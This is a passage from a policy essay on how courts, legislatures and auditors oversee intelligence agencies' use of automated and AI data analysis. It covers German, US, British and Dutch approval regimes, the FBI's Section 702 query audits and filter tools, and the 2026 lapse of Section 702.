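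The court did not ban automated analysis, accepting that police face growing volumes of data and that ordinary searches can be too slow. Hesse could keep using it until the end of September 2023 if officers justified each use in writing and left out data from wiretaps, undercover agents and similarly intrusive sources.

The visa search would fail this test for the intercepted call records. Overstaying a visa is much less serious than terrorism, and a search through everyone's records does not start from a specific lead. The border files could be different if the border authority itself used them for the task it had collected them for. The German test therefore applies to each dataset separately when data is used for a new purpose, which makes it harder to use merged data as if it had all come from one source.

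These laws governed the police, but *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities (DSK), treats the judgment's requirements as applying to the intelligence services too.

The case reached the court as a direct challenge to the law, which avoids some of the problems secrecy creates. The GFF, a German civil rights group that litigated it, also has complaints pending against several states' police laws. In Eickstädt's interview *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026), the group's lawyer Franziska Görlitz explains that people can challenge such laws directly because they often don't know that secret surveillance has affected them. The US Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), rejecting a challenge to Section 702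 because the challengers could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so.

German legislators have responded to the judgment mostly by creating more powers. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of federal and state legislation and notes that complaints are pending against two of the new laws. The court had shown legislators in detail how to make the analysis less intrusive, above all by restricting the data it uses. *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* (Bergemann and Kinz, 2026) finds that they have made little use of this guidance.

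When North Rhine-Westphalia introduced police data analysis, supporters called it a mild measure because it did not use AI. After the judgment, the state parliament allowed self-learning systems and the training of AI on police data. The state's data protection commissioner, Bettina Gayk, doubts that the new law is constitutional and says legislators took up none of her objections, according to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse in NRW* from the news site Netzpolitik.

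In April 2026 the federal cabinet approved bills giving similar powers to the Federal Police and the BKA, the federal criminal police. According to Dr. Web's *Palantir in fünf Bundesländern* (2026), critics object that the bills require no judge's approval. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, finds nothing in them to stop officers from searching far more data than they need.

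Constitutional review is also slow. Five years passed between Hesse's law and the judgment, and its police used the platform in the meantime.

### How the FISC approves Section 702 procedures

Prior approval is meant to catch a problem before any search takes place. Under Section 702, the FISC's approval works in four steps:

1. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court certifications that name the categories of foreign intelligence they want. With these come written procedures for choosing targets, for minimisation (how long agencies keep Americans' information and who sees it) and for searching the data.
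2. A judge checks the procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.
3. If the judge finds a defect, the government must correct it within 30 days or stop the collection it affects.
4. NSA staff then choose targets under the approved procedures without returning to the court.

In 2011 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that one form of NSA internet collection took in tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and that the rules for handling them were unconstitutional. The NSA tightened the rules and the court approved them. In 2018 the court rejected the FBI's rules for searching the data.

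Nobody outside the government knows whether the court has applied the same scrutiny to AI. Just Security reports that Congress has not addressed the use of AI on Section 702 data, and that any analysis by the court is classified. The court's rules of procedure require the government to point out novel technology in its submissions, but government lawyers might not regard a new model running on stored data as a new surveillance technique.

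The FISC would review the visa search only if the search required a change to the written procedures. The search would probably require one, because a search of Section 702 data generally has to be reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence. But Congress can change which purposes are proper. In 2024 it required the procedures to allow agencies to search Section 702 data when vetting any foreigner being processed for travel to the United States. This gave data that agencies already held a new use, close to the one the minister wants. Congress made this change in a public statute after a public debate, so voters could at least find out about it.

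### The British double lock and the Dutch review board

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 requires two people to approve a warrant, an arrangement known as the double lock. An intelligence agency applies to a minister, who must decide that the warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge, then reviews that decision, and the warrant takes effect only if the commissioner approves. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can appeal to the head of the commissioners, whose decision is final.

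Critics of the Act argued that the second lock is weak because commissioners apply the principles of judicial review. English courts traditionally use these principles to decide whether a minister's decision was lawful and reasonable, without substituting their own. But the Act also requires commissioners to look closely enough to protect privacy. A commissioner who takes this duty seriously has grounds to reject a poorly supported case, so the strength of the lock depends on the commissioner as well as on the Act's wording.

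In the British system, a bulk interception warrant must list the operational purposes for which staff may examine the material, in more detail than a phrase such as "national security". The agency needs approval from both the minister and a commissioner to add a purpose, which is a useful check on changes of purpose. Ordinary visa enforcement would not meet the Act's grounds for bulk interception, though the minister might try again by describing the target as organised people smuggling. A 2024 amendment loosened the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Once a commissioner has approved a category of these datasets, the agency can add similar ones by itself.

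The Netherlands has a review board, the TIB, which began work in 2018. At least two of its three members must have been judges, and the third can be a technical expert. After a minister approves the use of an intrusive power, the board decides whether the approval was lawful. If the board finds it unlawful, the approval lapses.

Under Dutch law, the services also need the minister's permission and the board's agreement for automated analysis of bulk-intercepted metadata they already hold, if the analysis aims to identify people or organisations. Of all these systems, the Dutch one comes closest to approving an AI search itself. The requirement would probably cover the visa search of intercepted call records but not of purchased location data, because it depends on the source of the data.

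### What refusal rates show

From 1979 to 2012 the FISC rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications for individual surveillance orders. Critics took this as proof that it was a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that over three months the court's questions had led to substantive changes in about 24% of matters. Later official statistics include changes as well as refusals. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications and approved 1,147 as submitted. It rejected 26 (1.6%) outright, denied 50 in part and modified 391, so it changed or refused 29% in total.

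In Britain, commissioners refuse only a tiny share of warrants. The Dutch board found a few per cent of requests unlawful in its early years. Agencies may drop or rewrite a weak application before anyone counts it, so the higher Dutch rate doesn't show that the board is stricter. A low refusal rate can mean that lawyers have learned what reviewers expect.

A low refusal rate can also mean that the judges heard only one side. The FISC approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, and the Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. The judges could not consider facts that the FBI had left out. It would be more useful to measure how often approvers change a request and how often an approved request is later found to be inaccurate. The refusal rate is almost meaningless for Section 702, because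 one annual approval of procedures covers every target.

### The European Court's end-to-end safeguards

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered how approval should fit with later controls. It reviewed Britain's bulk interception as it worked before the double lock was introduced. Human rights law has no blanket exclusion for national security like the one in the AI Act, so the court could examine the whole programme. It held that states may intercept in bulk, but that the intrusion grows over four stages: collecting communications, applying selectors to them, examining the results, and keeping or sharing what analysts find.

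The court therefore required what it called end-to-end safeguards. The state must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage. A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, must authorise the operation at the outset, when its object and scope are being defined. Independent supervision and review must follow. National law must also set out:

- the grounds for interception and the circumstances in which it may affect an individual
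- the procedures for authorisation and for selecting, examining and using material
- the precautions for sharing it, and the limits on storage
- the arrangements for independent supervision and later review

Britain had failed in three respects: a minister alone had authorised the interception, warrant applications had not described the categories of selectors analysts would use, and selectors linked to an identifiable person had not needed prior internal approval.

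The requirements about selectors suit an analyst who types in an email address but are a poor fit for a model that searches by meaning. The broader duty to assess each stage could fill this gap. On a reasonable reading, the visa search also gives the operation a new object and needs a new independent authorisation, though the court did not decide such a case.

### Delay and lost intelligence

Approval takes time, and some targets move quickly. The Dutch services complained that the rules hampered them against foreign hackers, who can change servers within hours. In 2024 the Netherlands adopted a temporary law for investigating countries with offensive cyber programmes. It moved some of the review board's checks to a watchdog that can intervene while an operation is running, and it let the services appeal against both bodies' decisions. Parliament therefore judged that the delay was doing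 some harm. Outsiders can't tell how much intelligence was lost, since the services could describe the best examples only in secret. NSPM-11 likewise blames "undue bureaucracy" for slowing the adoption of AI, but it gives no example.

Emergency procedures avoid much of the delay. The US attorney general can authorise an urgent wiretap and then has seven days to apply to the FISC. A British minister can add an urgent purpose to a bulk warrant at once, and a commissioner then has three working days to approve or reject it. These procedures suit an attack that may be hours away. They help less with exploratory work, when an agency wants to try a model on a dataset without knowing what it will find. Approving a limited trial would be more sensible for that work, with a ban on acting against anyone the trial identifies.

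Delay is a weak argument against requiring approval for a change of purpose like the visa search. The agency will still have the data next month, and nobody will die because an overstayer was found a month later, but a wrong decision could harm everyone in the records. Such changes are also rarer than searches, so an independent body could examine each one properly. If it had to approve every search, it would either hold up urgent work or start approving requests without reading them.

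## Recording and checking individual searches

Agencies mostly approve their own searches and keep records that others can check afterwards. The FBI has unusually detailed public rules for this because Congress and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) kept adding to them after FBI staff broke earlier ones.

### One search of Section 702 data

Suppose the charity the nurse phoned is a Section 702 target, and an FBI analyst wants to read any emails between them. The nurse is a "US person", a term that covers citizens and permanent residents but not someone living in the country on a temporary visa. The search would go through seven steps, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), a report by the Justice Department's internal watchdog:

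1. The analyst asks the system to include Section 702 data, which it otherwise leaves out.
2. The analyst enters an identifier, such as the nurse's email address, and marks it as belonging to a US person.
3. The analyst writes down a reason. It must give specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence, and the search must avoid bringing up much else.
4. An FBI lawyer approves the search before it runs, unless someone's life or safety is at risk. If it concerns a politician, a political organisation or a journalist, the FBI's deputy director must approve it too.
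5. The system logs the search term, the date, the analyst's identity and the reason.
6. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division audit the search within 180 days.
7. If they find that it broke the rules, the department reports it to the FISC and to Congress.

The analyst's request would probably pass, because the nurse's eleven calls to a target are specific facts. If the analyst mistyped the nurse's address, the search would count as a violation, because no facts would support a search for the mistyped address.

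No judge approves the search, and the FISC normally hears about it only if the auditors find fault. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal district court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to search Section 702 data for a US person, even if the agency collected the data lawfully. In practice, warrants were still not required after the ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. Requiring them would create a large but not unreasonable workload. The FBI reported 7,413 such searches in 2025, four to five times the number of applications the FISC received in 2017.

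### Minimisation

Agencies are generally supposed to delete the information they hold about Americans after five years if nobody has found a use for it. They can keep it longer if a senior official states in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence need. Faiza Patel, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns in Just Security that a language model could write these justifications in enormous numbers and leave the official to sign them. Analysts may also mark more material as potentially useful, in the hope that a model will find a connection later. The agencies publish nothing that would test this prediction.

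Reports also mask Americans' names, and readers must show a need to know a name before they can see it. The re-identification experiments suggest that a model may be able to work out the name anyway.

Since 2024 the FBI has also been barred from searching Section 702 data solely for evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life or safety and for legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence. Prosecutors must give defendants any evidence that helps the defense, and the FBI's searches for such material rose from 17 in 2023 to 113 in 2024 and 1,083 in 2025. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect (2026) that either the FBI had become much more diligent about defendants' rights or it was misusing the exception, and she suspects misuse. The numbers are compatible with both explanations, but an auditor could find out which is right by reading the requests from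 prosecutors.

All these limits are weaker for data collected under Executive Order 12333. Patel notes that the FBI has no specific rules for searching that data for information about Americans, beyond a general requirement that searches have a "valid purpose" and comply with the law. If the nurse's emails had come from bulk collection abroad, the analyst could have skipped most of the seven steps.

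### The FBI's record

From about 2016, Justice Department auditors found more and more improper FBI searches. Many came from "batch jobs", in which one employee ran a long list of names under a single justification. In 2018 the FISC held that the FBI's search procedures, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The court also noted that NSA and CIA staff had to write down why they were searching for an American, while FBI staff did not have to.

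The FBI responded by letting staff pick a reason from a drop-down menu. In 2021 the court questioned whether a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, and the FBI replaced the menu with an empty box. By then the auditors had reported improper searches for:

- people arrested during the protests of summer 2020
- people suspected of involvement in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021
- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign
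- members of Congress

Some improper searches were accidents. The FBI had set up its systems to search Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so that nobody would overlook a threat. Some employees did not know they were searching it. In 2021 the FBI reversed the default, and the number of searches fell steeply. Requiring a lawyer's approval for batch jobs also seems to have reduced improper searches. The auditors had traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. After September 2023, when the FBI extended the requirement to every batch job, the auditors found only two batch jobs that lacked a proper basis.

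In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. Much of it wrote existing FBI rules into law, which at least stops a later director from dropping them. It also introduced a requirement that a lawyer or supervisor approve every search for a US person, a ban on searching only for evidence of a crime, and a temporary duty to audit every search for a US person, which ran until 20 April 2026 at the latest.

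An official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives the FBI's yearly totals of searches for US persons:

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Much of the 94% fall in searches over three years probably reflects restraint. But several FBI and Justice Department officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General they worried that staff were now avoiding searches they should run and might miss a threat. Requests that needed the deputy director's approval sometimes waited weeks or months.

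The totals also don't show who the FBI was looking for. Senator Ron Wyden (2026), a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to colleagues that the category of searches that includes politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI refused to explain why. This is weaker evidence of abuse than Wyden takes it to be, because the FBI might search for a politician's name to find out whether foreign hackers are targeting him. But if the reason is that innocent, the FBI could presumably give at least a general explanation.

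### What "99 percent compliant" measures

FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in 2026 that the bureau's searches were "over 99 percent compliant", a remark quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*. The official fact sheet puts the rate at 98.9%. For the year to April 2025, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that auditors had faulted 127 of about 9,089 searches for US persons, which gives 98.6%. (The total is higher than the published count for 2024 partly because it includes repeat searches for the same term.)

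Only 68 of the 127 failed the basic test of purpose, facts and wording, so 99.3% of all searches passed it. Most of the other 59 lacked a lawyer's approval. Of the 68, 37 resulted from typing errors, and in another 13 the analyst had forgotten to narrow the search as planned. The other 18, or 0.2% of all searches, mostly lacked enough facts to justify them. If the records are complete, the failure rate was much lower than in 2021, when about 9.4% of the searches the auditors reviewed failed the test.

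The inspector general's office did not examine individual searches and relied on the auditors' judgements. It said that one good year could not show that the problems were over. Kash Patel also told Congress that he had introduced a "continuous double audit", in which both the Justice Department and an FBI audit office check the searches. The inspector general had found that the audit office had more than a dozen vacancies and was about to lose its independence within the FBI.

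Both compliance rates cover only searches that FBI staff had marked as being for a US person. In 2021 auditors found more than 60,000 searches with the wrong mark, and in over 90% of those the analyst had failed to mark a search for an American as one. After the 2024 reforms, auditors checked for such errors in a random sample of 498 searches marked as being for foreigners. Four broke the rules, including two that were actually for Americans.

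A sample of this size is good at measuring common mistakes but poor at finding rare abuse. If a share p of searches is abusive and auditors read n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one search in 10,000 is abusive, a random audit of 1,000 searches has about a 10% chance of including an abusive one, and an audit of 498 has about a 5% chance. For a 95% chance, the auditors would have to read about 30,000. They would also have to recognise the abuse, which is hard because an analyst looking up a former partner will write down a plausible reason.

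Auditors are more likely to find improper searches if they choose searches for journalists or politicians instead of drawing them at random. With fewer than 10,000 logged searches for Americans a year, they can also read every one, as the 2024 law required. AI could make that impossible, because an agent might run hundreds of searches to answer one question, and auditors would have to go back to sampling. With any of these methods, they cannot find a search that is missing from the log.

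### The filter tools

In August 2024 Justice Department officials learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that left searches out of the log. The FISC described the tool in a March 2025 opinion, which the government has since released and the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) summarises. FBI staff had used the tool to search Section 702 data for Americans without recording reasons or obtaining approval, and nobody counted or audited the searches. The department told the court that it had switched the tool off in early 2025. The inspector general's report confirms that the tool produced searches the FBI did not track.

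The FBI called the tool the "participants filter". According to a WIRED article, retold by the Romanian news agency Mediafax in *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre despre modul în care sunt supravegheați*, it let an analyst select someone who had been in contact with a surveillance target and open that person's messages. In the nurse's case, the analyst could have started with the charity, clicked on her name in a list of its contacts and read her emails, without typing her address or giving a reason.

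The published figures for 2024 therefore leave out an unknown number of searches. The compliance rate for the year to April 2025 has the same gap, because the tool was in use for most of that period. The campaign group Demand Progress says the government did not preserve an audit trail. If so, nobody can determine whose messages the analysts opened.

The FISC issued another opinion on 17 March 2026, but it is secret, so less is certain about what happened next. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee confirmed that the opinion exists when they wrote to the administration asking for its release. Wyden says it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, but he has given the details only in a classified letter that other senators can read in a secure room.

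The rest comes from the press. The *New York Times* obtained unclassified talking points that the administration had sent to Congress. According to the newspaper, the court objected to filter tools at several agencies and ordered the agencies to "re-engineer" them to comply with the rules on searching for Americans. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* adds, citing the *Times*, that the court treated narrowing results to one American's messages as a search for that person. The Brennan Center, relying on press reports, says that the FBI used a similar tool after the first one was switched off, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and the CIA also had such tools. The court still renewed the programme for a year, and the Justice Department is reportedly appealing against part of the ruling.

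The talking points make the basic story fairly credible, because the administration had no obvious reason to invent a judicial rebuke. They don't show how many people the searches affected or whether anyone had an improper motive. The legal deadline for publishing the opinion or a summary passed on 13 September 2026, as Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. The opinion was still secret on 24 November, when EPIC sued to obtain it.

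The dispute is over what counts as a search. The statute defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications from the stored data. The government has not published its defence of the filters, but it could reasonably argue that the analyst has already searched lawfully for the foreign target and is only sorting the results. After all, an analyst allowed to read all the charity's emails could scroll down to the nurse's. Goitein argues that the rule should cover any attempt to find or open an American's information "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". Her version makes more sense, because the analyst reads the same emails whether he types the nurse's address or clicks on her name.

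### Search by meaning

An analyst who uses a filter still chooses which American to search for, but Faiza Patel argues that a language model can remove this step. The approval rule and the log both depend on someone entering an identifier for a US person, and a search by meaning doesn't need one. The model can also write and refine its own search terms. Patel concludes that a model can evade the limits on reaching particular Americans "by accessing all Americans' information".

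The analyst might ask who has been helping the charity move goods abroad. That question contains no identifier for an American, so the FBI could treat it as an ordinary search. The search would still have to be reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence, but the analyst would not have to write down a reason or ask a lawyer, and auditors would probably never see it. The answer could include the nurse's name and a summary of her emails.

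Older searches had a version of this problem. An analyst who typed the charity's name could come across the nurse, but only by reading the results, which took time. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Salon that people once had to go through the collected data and draw their own inferences, and that a computer can now do it. AI makes the gap in the rules much easier to exploit. Agencies don't disclose how they use language models on Section 702 data, so it is unknown whether they are exploiting the gap there.

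An obvious remedy is a fuller log that records the analyst's question, every search the model ran, the records it retrieved and the answer it gave. Recording only the question and the answer would not be enough, because Wen and Li found that models sometimes identified a person and then left the name out of the answer. With the full record, an auditor could see that the system had retrieved the nurse's emails and shown them to the analyst. The agency could then count this as a search for her, even though nobody typed her address.

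Logging would leave some problems unsolved:

- The list of retrieved records could be huge. If the model compares everyone in the data, the log has to include everyone or leave out people the system examined and ranked low.
- The system has to know who is American. FBI staff often got this wrong even when they had chosen the person themselves.
- The log would itself hold a great deal of private information, so it would need its own limits on access and retention.
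- A log of searches would miss whatever a model had learned about people if the agency had trained it on the data.

A log also cannot record an analyst's reason for searching for a particular person if the analyst had none. Under the present rules, the analyst must have facts about the nurse before searching for her. With search by meaning, the analyst does not know of her until the system produces her name. The closest substitute for requiring facts beforehand would be to hide Americans' names and messages in the answer until the analyst had given a reason for seeing each one and a lawyer had agreed.

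The FBI has tried something similar. From 2019 its systems hid the contents of Section 702 results until the user gave a reason for searching for an American. Auditors found employees who had got round this and read the messages anyway, so in September 2023 the FBI began to demand the reason before the search. That fix isn't available when the search itself finds the person. The agency would have to make the hiding work, and the auditors would have to test whether it did. (Tamper-evident logs would help them to notice if someone had altered the record.)

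The analyst could also be required to justify the question itself, whether or not it named an American. Since June 2023, at least one mid-sized FBI office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches for foreigners. Staff there told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the lawyers could handle the workload and that analysts liked having a record to protect them if someone later questioned a search. This suggests the rule is practical when people write the searches. An AI agent running hundreds of searches would need approval for the task as a whole, with limits on which data it could search and how many people it could name.

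Patel wants Congress to make agencies show that their rules on retention, masking and searching still work when they use these models. To test the search rules, an agency could add records of fictional Americans to a copy of the data, have analysts ask the model ordinary questions, and count how often it revealed one of these people without triggering the approval rule.

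## Control by the legislature

Congress could write such a test into law and refuse to pay for any system that failed it. Legislatures create, fund and can abolish intelligence agencies, which formally gives them more power over the agencies than any other outside body has. But members often find out late what an agency is doing, and they have little to gain by investigating.

### The legislature's tools

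A statute can ban a use of AI in every agency, and a new president can't rescind it the way Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum. A legislature can also use the budget to control a system that no statute mentions. American agencies may spend money on intelligence only if Congress has specifically authorised it, though the details are in a classified annex that members must read in a secure room.

A surveillance power with an expiry date ends unless Congress votes to renew it. Without an expiry date, legislators who want to restrict the power have to pass a bill, which the president can veto. When a power is about to expire, a president who wants to keep it needs Congress to pass a bill, so legislators can demand changes in return. Senate confirmation gives senators similar leverage, because they can reject a nominee who won't answer their questions.

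Closed hearings let officials discuss secrets, but members can get little help evaluating what they hear. In July 2003 the White House briefed Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on a secret programme of warrantless surveillance. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff.

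Officials can mislead the public in open hearings when no member is free to correct them. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not say so. The public found out three months later from documents that NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked.

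Committees can also subpoena documents and witnesses, but the majority party usually controls this power, and officials can cause delays by refusing to comply. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

### Inspections and complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways of overseeing an agency. In "police patrols", legislators routinely examine a sample of the agency's work for violations. In "fire alarms", they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups notice violations and complain to the agency, a court or Congress.

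McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer to wait for complaints. Inspection takes time, most of what legislators inspect turns out to be fine, and voters give them no credit for checking it. Someone who complains has already found the problem and will be grateful for help. Apparent neglect may therefore be a fairly effective form of control that takes little effort.

That works for a factory owner who thinks a safety inspector has treated him unfairly, but not for the nurse, who never learned of the search. If she complains about the airport stops, she can't say whether a search, a watchlist or a mix-up with someone of the same name caused them. The agency will probably tell her congressman's office that it can neither confirm nor deny anything. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that members of Congress have little reason to master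 intelligence, because it has few organised interest groups and offers them little reward at elections.

The complaints about intelligence that have led Congress to act have mostly followed leaks, as in 1974 and 2013. Without leaks, Congress has to inspect the agencies itself or make someone else inspect them and report back. In 2024, for example, it required an audit of every FBI search for an American. The audit covered only logged searches, so it missed those that analysts made with the filter tools.

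### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, who was a legal adviser at the National Security Council under Biden, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI also makes inspection harder. Citizens can't watch national security agencies directly, so they rely on congressional committees, courts, and lawyers and inspectors within the executive to check that an agency obeys the law, acts competently, has reasons for its decisions and answers for its mistakes. Deeks calls these public law values. Secrecy, the first black box, has always made them difficult to enforce.

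The AI itself is a second obstacle to oversight. Even when a committee questions the right official in a closed session, he may be unable to explain why the system ranked a particular person as it did, because its developers can't explain it either. The agency's lawyers may have approved the system without being able to check what the engineers told them. Competition with China also pushes agencies to adopt AI quickly. Deeks accepts that they should use it, and her remedies are meant to help overseers keep up.

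She wants lawyers and policy officials within the executive to take part while engineers are still designing a system. She also looks to those outside the usual chain of oversight, including technology companies, foreign allies and leakers, who can sometimes apply pressure that the public can't. Internationally, she has more hope for modest agreements among small groups of states than for a global treaty.

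For Congress, Deeks proposes a law on high-risk uses of AI modelled on the one for covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad. The covert action law works roughly like this:

1. The president signs a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy goals and is important to national security.
2. The finding names the agencies taking part, and it can't authorise them to break the constitution or a statute.
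3. The president reports it to both intelligence committees before the operation starts, or in extraordinary circumstances only to eight congressional leaders.
4. The president reports significant changes in the same way.

Under a similar law for AI, the president would have had to approve in writing the system that flagged the nurse, and the committees would have known about it in advance. The fourth step would probably also have caught the minister's plan to search for people who had overstayed their visas.

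Congress tightened the covert action rules in 1991 after the Iran–Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, had torn up a finding that the president had signed. Current law would make such conduct riskier but still gives the committees no veto. Members who object can complain in private or try to cut the funding.

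The covert-action model fits AI imperfectly, because a covert operation is a distinct event that somebody decides to begin, whereas an agency may use one AI model for hundreds of tasks and update it every few weeks. Effective oversight would depend heavily on who decides which uses are high risk, and an agency has reasons to keep that list short. So far, secrecy seems to have caused Congress more trouble than opaque AI models have. The filter tools sorted messages by participant, which any legislator can understand, but most members didn't know the tools existed.

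### Total Information Awareness

Poindexter returned to government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and by 2002 he was running Total Information Awareness at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme was an early plan for the kind of system that flagged the nurse. It was meant to search huge numbers of government and commercial records, such as travel bookings and purchases, for patterns that might precede a terrorist attack.

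DARPA had described its Total Information Awareness programme openly, so people could complain about it. Newspapers reported on the programme in November 2002. In February 2003 Congress made further funding depend on a detailed report and barred agencies from using the programme on Americans without new legislation. That September it cut off the programme's money and closed Poindexter's office.

The clause that cut the funding made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which Congress paid for through a classified annex. Agencies could use these tools only in military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against non-citizens. In *TIA Lives On*, a 2006 National Journal article, the journalist Shane Harris traced what had happened to the program's main parts. He added to the account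 in later work.

| Part of the programme | Purpose | After September 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype system | Link the search tools so that analysts at several agencies could use them together | Moved to a research office at NSA headquarters and renamed Basketball |
| Genoa II | Help analysts and officials to anticipate attacks | Moved to the same office and renamed Topsail |
| Work on disease outbreaks, war games and translation | Early warning, planning and processing of foreign languages | Continued openly with Congress's permission |
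| Privacy research | Hide identities until a search was authorised, and record every search | Ended |

When Wyden asked about the transfers at an open hearing in February 2006, the director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they didn't know. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA when the projects moved there, asked to answer in closed session.

The text of the law suggests that the members of Congress who wrote the exception chose to keep the tools, although people often describe the episode as agencies defying Congress. The cut closed an office whose plans included searching Americans' records, and it limited what agencies could do with the surviving parts. But outsiders can't tell whether the agencies kept to those limits, and the cut ended the research that might have made it easier to check.

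Two months before Congress cut off funding for Poindexter's project, Rockefeller told Cheney that the secret surveillance programme reminded him of it. Congress as a whole had read about Poindexter's project in the newspapers, but only a handful of members knew about the secret programme, and they couldn't mention it.

A funding ban on a named system would probably be even less effective today, because an agency can do the same job with a general-purpose model that it bought for something else. A ban on a use, such as searching Americans' records for suspicious patterns before anyone is a suspect, would still apply if the software moved to another office under another name.

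### How Section 702 expired and collection continued

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, most recently until 20 April 2026. That week, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026), House leaders failed to pass either a five-year extension with limited changes or an 18-month extension with no changes, and Congress passed a ten-day extension instead.

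On 29 April the House voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) lists the bill's main changes: approval by lawyers before the FBI looked up an American, a written justification sent to ODNI for each search, and up to five years in prison for misuse. The bill did not require a warrant. House leaders had also added an unrelated ban on a digital dollar, which the Senate would not accept, so Congress passed another short extension.

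By June the argument was partly about Bill Pulte, a housing regulator whom Trump had made acting director of national intelligence after Tulsi Gabbard resigned. Democrats refused to back an extension while Pulte held the post, IBTimes UK reports. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, and the law expired the next day. Trump had by then nominated Jay Clayton, a former head of the financial markets regulator, whom the Senate confirmed on 28 July. The expiry date thus helped Democrats get a director whom senators had questioned and confirmed, though Pulte ran the office in the meantime.

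Surveillance continued because of a transition clause, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Any order, authorisation or directive already issued under Section 702 stays in force until it expires. The FISC had approved a year of collection on 17 March 2026, so agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. The orders to phone and internet companies remain binding, and the law still protects companies that comply from lawsuits.

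Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, warned before the lapse that continued collection was "not a certainty", as News From The States reported. The risk that companies would refuse to hand over data now looks small. When Yahoo refused in 2008, during a gap between the previous law and Section 702, the FISC ordered it to comply. A company that refused today could face fines of $250,000 a day or more, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). Clayton himself testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the communications collected, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* notes.

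The effective deadline is therefore the expiry of the court's approval, which the government can influence to some extent. The government obtained the latest approval 34 days before the law was due to expire in April, so surveillance could continue for most of a year after that date. With so long left on the approval, the law's expiry can't stop surveillance quickly, but legislators can hold out for changes without worrying that collection will stop overnight. If Congress wanted a stricter deadline, it could make court approvals end within, say, 60 days of the law's expiry.

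Expiry also ends only the power to collect. It doesn't make agencies delete what they already hold, so an AI system could go on searching years of stored messages after March 2027. Bulk collection under Executive Order 12333 and purchases from data brokers have no expiry date. In June, Grassley and Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap left by the lapse. If a president issued such an order, the statute's expiry could leave Congress with less control over surveillance.

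### Debating the law without the court's opinion

In 2026 Congress debated the law while the court's latest opinion on it was secret, even though a deadline for renewal should at least make the government explain itself. At the end of April, Cotton and his Democratic vice chair, Mark Warner, asked the administration to publish the opinion within 15 days, but it did not. In July Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, told senators in writing that he expected to release it before the legal deadline of 13 September, but the administration missed that date too.

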